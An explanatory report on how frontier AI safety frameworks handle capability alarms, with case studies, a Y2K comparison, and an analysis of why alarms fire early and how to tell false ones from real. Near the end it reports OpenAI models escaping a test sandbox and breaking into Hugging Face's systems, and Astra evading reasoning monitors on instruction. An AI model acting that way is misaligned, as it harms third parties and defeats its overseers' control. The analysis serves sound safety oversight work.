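# How AI safety commitments should handle repeated capability alarms that prove benign

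## What is a capability alarm, and what is supposed to follow one?

A capability alarm is a finding that an AI model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, or that its developer cannot rule this out. The finding comes from tests that AI companies run on their frontier models, the most capable models of the day, before release and often during training. Companies test whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, whether it could break into well-defended computer systems, and whether it could speed up AI research so much that human oversight falls behind. For each ability, a company sets a capability threshold, the level at which it says it will act. Acting usually means putting safeguards in place, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as blocking harmful requests or protecting the model from theft.

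An if-then commitment links the threshold to safeguards. In the general form given by a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that conditions for halting development recur across companies' policies.

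This form of commitment appeals to people who disagree about the future. Those who expect dangerous abilities within a year get protections within a year, while those who expect them in several decades, or never, give up little beyond what it takes to run the tests. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists this compromise among the main benefits of the approach. The compromise works only if the alarm rarely goes off when there is no danger.

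### One cycle, for a biological-weapons threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in enough detail to follow one case through. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must exceed what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021, so a model that merely repeats a textbook does not qualify.

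The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment for measuring how much a model would help amateurs make and use a weapon. Testers would give determined amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. No one can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that involve a harmless organism but pose the same practical difficulties, though this is still slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat line, see where the amateurs get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the most common method when the primer appeared in 2024.

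OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its refusals.

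Staff then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which can mean attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, assessments by outside evaluators, or laboratory studies. The panel weighs the automated scores along with how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, so the scores alone do not settle the finding.

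If the panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and match each with a safeguard and a way to check it. For biology, the safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and giving fuller access only to trusted people. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. The panel reviews the evidence and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

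Checking continues after release. At its own biological threshold, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relies partly on classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October 2026 that the company had met a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them.

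The "then" half of the commitment is therefore less automatic than the if-then formula suggests, because people decide both whether the alarm has gone off and whether the response is good enough.

### Three frameworks as they now stand

The frameworks that matter most here are those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and each is built differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise it, but OpenAI was still classifying models under it in September 2026. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties and leaves the April 2025 framework in force.

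| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, cyber, manipulation and AI research, with alert thresholds below them; "tracked" levels for lesser harms |
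| What follows | The company's own planned safeguards; stricter recommendations for the whole industry; a Risk Report every three to six months | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Experts judge how close the model is; a response plan, usually with safeguards |
| If safeguards are not ready | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations; a pause possible in others | High: no release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No general release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |

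OpenAI's design stays closest to the if-then formula. Anthropic started with that formula too. Its first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter on its own. The policy now relies much more on the Risk Reports, in which the company argues in public that its models' risks are acceptable. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case on misaligned AI in eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

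Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels that mark danger, so a model that reaches an alert threshold may not have reached the critical level. The company must then find out how close the model is to that level. If the model is still far from it and the risks remain acceptable, the response plan may include moving the alert threshold. Recalibration, which means changing a threshold or test because of evidence about how well it tracks danger, is therefore part of how Google DeepMind ordinarily handles an alarm.

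All three companies also allow a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a model adds little danger because comparable models exist elsewhere. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI confirms that this has happened, announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can consider the weak safeguards of similar public models when it estimates how much risk its own release would add. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

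### Why alarms fire early

Thorough tests take time, and models keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic dropped its three-month testing interval in 2024 because the frequent rounds were displacing more comprehensive work. But a model can improve more between tests when the interval is longer. For this reason, Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

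Safeguards also take time to prepare, so OpenAI commits to starting work on them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding. A company that waited for proof that a model was dangerous would have no safeguards ready when the proof came.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts, connect it to better tools or train it further. So OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

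For these reasons companies leave a safety buffer between the level at which the alarm fires and the level they consider dangerous. Choosing its width is close to guesswork. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to specify precisely how much margin a threshold needs.

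If abilities grow gradually, each line of models passes through the buffer before it reaches the danger level, so the first alarm will usually concern a model that does not yet have the dangerous ability. The exception is a new model that leaps the whole buffer at once. An alarm for a model still in the buffer counts as a false alarm here because the danger is absent, even though the alarm worked as designed. A narrower buffer would produce fewer false alarms but more misses, cases where the danger is present and no alarm fires.

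### The "cannot rule out" standard

Most of the tests are easier than the real task, because the real task is illegal, dangerous or too slow to stage. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, failing such a test is therefore informative, because a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide an amateur through it. Passing proves much less, since the model may be able to do the harder task, may only be good at quizzes, or may have memorised similar questions from its training data.

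A company with such a result must choose between waiting for proof of danger and acting whenever it cannot show that the danger is absent. Under the second rule, the "cannot rule out" standard, doubt counts as an alarm. Google DeepMind uses the phrase to define one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when it is capable enough of stealth, and aware enough of its own situation, that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. OpenAI applied the standard in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development.

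Some false alarms are then certain, even with good tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests twenty models over several years and that two of them are dangerous. Its tests never clear a dangerous model, and they clear twelve of the eighteen safe ones. The company cannot clear the other six safe models or the two dangerous ones, so eight alarms go off, and six of them are false.

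The share is likely to get worse as models improve, unless the tests improve too. Once models get everything right on a test, it can no longer separate strong models from dangerous ones. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company worried the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from more recent flaws. It also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, so a "cannot rule out" finding can also be the first sign that a model has the dangerous capability.

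### What each alarm costs

Acting on an uncertain alarm delays work and uses computing power. After the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The alarm did not cause all the delays, because a two-week halt to some training in the same period followed a security incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI also warned that the added checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack.

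Holding back a product altogether is an even greater sacrifice. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The stated reason was the pace of development, not a particular threshold, but a company that promises to pause commits itself to the same kind of sacrifice.

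The benefits of this spending are much harder to see. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Events of that size are rare. Even a model with the feared ability may go years without causing one, because few people try to misuse it or because the safeguards stop those who do. Most alarms will therefore be benign, meaning that nobody has seen the feared kind of harm afterwards, whatever the reason.

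This strains the original compromise. The sceptic agreed to tests and expected to accept safeguards only if the danger turned out to be real. With early alarms and a "cannot rule out" standard, the sceptic has to accept safeguards repeatedly, and each time can point out that nothing happened.

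## When has an alarm proved benign?

An alarm can prove benign in five different ways, only one of which gives a company a straightforward reason to raise its threshold.

### Five reasons why nothing happened

The simplest explanation is that the alarm was false and the model never had the ability. The best evidence would be that the model fails a harder, more realistic test even after skilled testers have done all they can to draw the ability out. Even this would not be proof. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that passing a test shows an ability is present, but failing one cannot show it is absent, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers connected the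 same model to better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A company that is still confident the alarm was false should improve the test, or perhaps narrow the safety buffer, but it has learned nothing new about which level of ability is dangerous.

A second possibility is that the model has the ability but the ability does not lead to the harm, so the company has put the threshold in the wrong place. A model might talk a novice through one laboratory procedure while novices keep failing at a different step. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic's experts described work on chemical and biological weapons as prone to failure, often with one or more bottlenecks. To identify this case, researchers would need a trial of the whole task in which people with the model succeed no more often than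 people without it, and a record of where they got stuck. The company could then raise the threshold, or rewrite it around the step that actually stops people.

Safeguards may also have prevented the harm. Tests in which the model gives dangerous help once testers remove the safeguards would support this explanation, as would records of real users who sought that help and did not get it. A lack of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence, since it could mean that nobody tried or that the monitoring missed those who did. If safeguards did prevent the harm, the threshold should stay where it is, because relaxing them would remove that protection.

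The company may also have been lucky, if the model was dangerous and the safeguards had gaps but nobody with the will and the skill exploited them. Investigators can look for periods when safeguards were off or easy to defeat. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. The gap does not show that the models involved were dangerous, but Anthropic cannot credit its filters with the absence of harm from those chats. Calling this luck may be slightly unfair, because capable attackers may be rare for lasting reasons. Still, when a single attack could kill thousands of people, their rarity is a poor reason to raise the threshold. Organisations often find such escapes reassuring, but the company should respond by closing the gap.

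Finally, it may be too early to know. Anthropic expects AI to add to the weapons risk mainly by helping with processes that take a long time and many conversations, so a few months without known harm after release would be expected whether or not the model is dangerous. Until people have had access to the model for long enough that such harm could be prepared and come to light, the company has no grounds for moving the threshold in either direction, though it can set a date to look again.

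### The argument for a higher threshold

Four premises are needed to conclude that an alarm's threshold is too low because the alarm fired and no harm followed, although the argument sounds like common sense.

1. **The alarm fired, and no harm of the feared kind has followed.** This is usually true as far as anyone can tell, though harm can go unnoticed.
2. **Enough time has passed for the harm to appear.** This fails if it is too early to know.
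3. **If the model had been dangerous, the harm would have happened.** This fails if safeguards prevented the harm, or if the company was lucky.
4. **If a model is not dangerous and still sets off the alarm, the threshold is too low.** This fails if the model never had the ability. The fault then lies in the test, or there is no fault at all because the alarm fired inside a safety buffer, as the company intended.

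All four premises hold only when the model has the ability and the ability does not lead to the harm. Someone who wants the threshold raised therefore has to show both, and a year without incidents is not enough to establish either.

A capability alarm is a claim about what a model can do. Part of the argument's appeal may come from treating the alarm as a forecast of an attack, which would be wrong if no attack came. But a model can have the ability without an attack occurring, because an attack also needs an attacker, materials, time and a way past the safeguards. The absence of attacks is still some evidence against the alarm, since a dangerous model is more likely to have led to one by now, but it cannot refute the alarm by itself. A direct test of the ability comes much closer to refuting it.

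### Ruling out and ruling in

Capability tests often leave open whether a model has reached a danger threshold. If the model fails a quick test, that can be enough for a company to show that it falls short of the threshold. Showing that the model has reached it requires a test much closer to the real task, which takes far longer. Until that test is done, the model may have passed the quick tests while nobody has a convincing result from the slower ones.

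When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed stronger safeguards, but it could not rule this out. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be sufficiently far below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Under the "cannot rule out" standard in its rules at the time, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards to any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution and said that it might remove them if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

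Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". Even a large laboratory trial did not resolve it, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had already observed in its 2025 report that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, which is when the answer matters most.

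Anthropic's 2026 statement about Opus 4 does not show that the 2025 alarm was false. According to WDBO, a radio station, Anthropic said the model had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 alarm was about novices, who need different help.

The evidence for ruling out a danger can also weaken. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, so the finding rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

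While a model is in this middle position, an outsider cannot tell a false alarm from a real danger that safeguards or luck have contained, so the company should count the alarm as unresolved. This is awkward because safeguards cost money every month and the uncertainty makes them harder to justify. Anthropic found that its own doubts gave it only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

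### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a good test of the scheme because people still disagree about whether the work to fix it prevented serious failures or was an overreaction. Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates or maintenance schedules. Companies and governments worldwide spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing the faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

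Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that prevention worked. His strongest evidence comes from organisations that tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. These tests are valuable because their results do not depend on what happened later. Similarly, testing an AI model without its safeguards can reveal a danger that the public never sees.

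Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had doubted the threat in print before 2000, argues the opposite in *The Y2K scare*: most of the money was wasted. Schools and small firms that had done little to prepare reopened in January with few problems, and Italy, which English-speaking countries had criticised for its slow start, was fine too. He adds that the evidence was available in advance. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. Thomas does record a failure of British card machines in December 1999, which retailers said had cost them $5 million, but this was much less serious than the collapse people had feared.

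Comparing countries that spent more on Y2K with those that spent less should help show whether the spending was needed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for how many digital systems it had. Thomas quotes figures of about $195 per line for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. Serious disruption was almost absent everywhere, including in the countries that spent least.

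That seems to count against the theory that spending prevented the harm, but repairs had been made in the low-spending countries too. Italy's government appointed a coordinator only at the end of 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him that the problem was already fixed. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) suggests that multinational companies had been working with the utilities without telling the government. Late starters also got more for their money. Thomas recalls that repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually only a few pennies, because automated tools had improved. In Russia and Ukraine, some power plants had faults in their automatic systems, and staff ran the plants by hand.

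The outcomes are also uncertain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, notes that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise faults they could quietly fix.

Quiggin anticipated some of this, asking whether Australia should have done the same if latecomers could borrow other people's work so cheaply. That is a strong point about how much any one country should have spent, but it does not show that the alarm was false, because the latecomers needed others to find the faults and build the tools first.

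Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if one asks about particular kinds of equipment instead of Y2K as a whole, because all five explanations turn out to apply somewhere:

- **The fault was absent.** In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the end of 1999, testing had brought the estimate down to 0.001%.
- **The fault was present but did little harm.** Forecasting maps at the French weather service gave the date as 1 January 19100.
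- **Repairs prevented the harm.** The Swedish utility found its reactor's fault a year and a half before the date that would have set it off.
- **Luck prevented the harm.** Instruments that measure visibility on British runways shut down at 4 a.m. on 1 January, when the weather was fine and nobody was flying.
- **It was too early to know.** From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong test results. Some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome heard that they needed no further tests. The error came to light only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected births.

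The alarm was right about many large date-dependent systems and badly wrong about most chips, and much of the money spent checking minor equipment was probably wasted. Quiggin's position is closer to this than it appears from the argument between the two camps, since he would have repaired the critical systems vigorously and left the rest until something broke. Waiting for a failure is sensible for a payroll program, but much less so for a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time.

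Almost nobody seriously evaluated what had happened after Y2K passed. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that every side had claimed victory and that hardly anyone had changed their mind since.

### What would count against an alarm?

A sceptic could object that a company with five explanations to choose from can excuse any alarm. Quiggin makes a similar complaint about Y2K. People who recommended a full programme of repairs ran little risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

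The objection succeeds against a company that picks its explanation afterwards and never checks it, but people can check each explanation. If safeguards prevented the harm, the model should give dangerous help when testers remove them. If the company was lucky, investigators should be able to find both evidence that the model was dangerous and the gap that an attacker could have used. If it is too early to know, the company should be able to say when it will know.

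Several observations would count against the alarm itself:

- People with the model do no better than a control group on tasks close to the real one, although testers have removed the refusals and worked hard on the prompts and tools.
- Users get past the safeguards, attempt the dangerous task, and fail at the very step where the model should have helped.
- An equally capable model has been freely available without safeguards for longer than the harm would take to prepare, and those who tried to misuse it got nowhere. If hardly anyone tried, this says little, just as Italy's quiet January said little about countries where nobody had made repairs.
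- Closer inspection sharply lowers the estimate of the danger, as it did for the chips.
- Smaller incidents that should come before the main harm fail to appear by the date that the alarm's defenders gave.

The first two results would be the most persuasive, because they bear directly on what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. On the day the alarm fires, before it knows whether the following months will pass without incident, a company could write down which of these results would change its mind.

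## Which capability alarms have AI companies reported, and what came of them?

Between March 2025 and August 2026, AI companies reported at least five notable capability alarms. One has proved right, one was probably false, and the other three are unresolved. The table also includes a near-alarm, Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic partly treated it as an alarm.

| Date | Model | Danger | What the company announced | Action | Later evidence | Which explanation fits |
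|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Cyberattacks | Model had passed an early-warning threshold | Faster work on safeguards; a response plan | Google's own view: still below the critical level | Ability absent; alarm fired inside the safety buffer |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards | Ambiguous laboratory trial; Anthropic credits a later model with the ability | Unresolved |
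| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards for the High level | None decisive | Unresolved |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model for cyber | Cyberattacks | Treated as High | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring | A later High model took part in a real break-in | Unresolved |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automated AI research | Below the threshold, but harder to rule out | A report on sabotage risk | Newer models still below in August, with less confidence | Not an alarm |
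| August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out Critical | Some work paused; tighter security | OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September | None needed: the alarm was right |

### Google's early warning on cyberattacks

When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it disclosed that the model had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. At the critical level above that threshold, a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the model card, Google's description of the model and its risks. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting its response plan in place.

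This implies that Google believed the model was still below the critical level. If Google was right, the alarm was false, although the only evidence is Google's own word. The alert is easier to assess than most because it came with a rough forecast. If a later Gemini reached the critical level within months, that would suggest the margin was about right. If none did for several years, that would suggest the alert triggers too early.

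Newman and colleagues, most of whom work on AI security policy at Berkeley, called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

### Anthropic's precaution on biological weapons

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. Its plans for these safeguards, published in October 2024, were to tailor access to different groups of users, screen requests and answers in real time, run slower and deeper checks for misuse, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Separate measures would make the model's weights harder to steal. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that it had done all this with a reasonable burden on its operations. The burden was therefore tolerable even if the alarm was false, but Anthropic expected that it might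 not be able to meet the requirements for higher levels alone.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, the company's label for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It went further with Mythos 5.1, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. About a year earlier, the company had been unable to rule out this kind of ability in its models.

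That makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 alarm as a worry about something AI models would never do. It does not show that Opus 4 had the ability, because Mythos 5.1 is a much later model. Anthropic's judgement is also weaker evidence than watching novices succeed at the whole task, so the threshold could still be in the wrong place.

Anthropic is now approaching the same difficulty at its next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But it notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly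 on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The Next Web reported that contractors' conversations went unfiltered for eleven months after the release of Opus 4. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report, explains that this traffic was labelled as internal use. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Contractors are not a random sample of would-be attackers, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that the models were safe.

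### Why a laboratory trial did not settle the question

Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do hands-on laboratory work, to get better evidence than quizzes could give. The February 2026 announcement calls the results ambiguous but doesn't give the number of participants or their success rates. Stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended, so even a clear result would not have shown how much risk the newer models posed.

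Small effects are also hard to detect in trials of this kind. According to thezvi, the August report cites a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift, meaning people with a model did 1.42 times as well on the study's measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices complete a difficult procedure without a model and 7% complete it with one, a ratio of 1.4. Researchers would need roughly 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Few laboratories could train and supervise so many novices, and a smaller trial could easily miss a real effect of this size.

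Even with a precise estimate, people could disagree about what counts as dangerous. thezvi is not very worried by an uplift of 1.42, since AI speeds up most mental work, and would worry more about a tenfold acceleration or about people doing things they could not otherwise do. But a modest increase in the chance of success could still matter if many people were trying and one success might kill thousands. A company that wants a trial to settle an alarm therefore has to decide beforehand how large an uplift would count as dangerous.

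### OpenAI's High ratings

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High, its first such rating in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the feared kind of help.

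In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then, using refusal training, classifiers and later checks for abuse. OpenAI can treat a model as High without establishing that it has the capability, so the rating alone does not show whether the alarm was correct.

When no harm followed an alarm, the model's refusals were not necessarily the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also rated High for cyber, refused only 59% of forbidden requests in a test that used jailbreaks. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection, so the other 41% would not all have succeeded in normal use.

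### A near-alarm on automated research

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked.

Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did something similar anyway by publishing a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report, when it launched Opus 4.5, for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline finding, because much of the protective work no longer depended on whether the model had crossed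 the threshold. It was also relatively easy, since writing a report is much less of a burden than holding back a model.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold, basing it on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It concluded that its models remained below the new threshold and that the risk was low, though it was less confident than before. One piece of evidence was a test in which a model must find the underlying cause of problems from Anthropic's own research. thezvi reports that Model 2, an internal model, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

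Anthropic described the doubling as a potential early warning. It most fears a much more extreme outcome, in which automation produces the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in resources within a year. If this alarm goes off, the first months without a catastrophe will therefore provide little evidence about whether Anthropic set it correctly.

### Astra, an uncertain alarm that proved right

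On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyber. It announced this the next day. A model is Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

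Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

The pause that attracted most attention had a different main cause, a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from scores on their attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. OpenAI later explained that the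 pause followed the break-in and covered some of Astra's training. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. Because the two events overlapped, nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much delay the Astra alarm alone caused.

Meanwhile, after Astra got a perfect score on the public benchmark, testers built a new one from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September based on these results and expert tests on a hardened browser and operating system.

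The cyberattack alarm took 25 days to resolve, while the biological weapons alarm for Opus 4 remains open. The subject of the test probably explains much of the difference. Experts can legally attack software on their own machines, and a working attack directly proves that the model can produce one, whereas tests for biological weapons must stop short of the real task.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first giving only a small group access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company had concluded that its safeguards were good enough, and some of its evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

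OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules on its own, and in most tests it was less inclined. But confirming that an alarm was right does not show that the response is strong enough, and OpenAI made both judgements about its own product.

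### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were looking for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company.

The incident caused harm, but on a far smaller scale than OpenAI reserves its framework for. The models gained extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports no effect on OpenAI's customer data.

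Astra was not involved. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and neither OpenAI's July disclosure nor its August account gives a rating for it under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI had protected Sol against misuse by customers because of its High rating, but it left those protections off in the test to measure the model's full ability. This fits OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards for a High model before release. The break-in happened during development, when the framework requires safeguards only for a Critical model.

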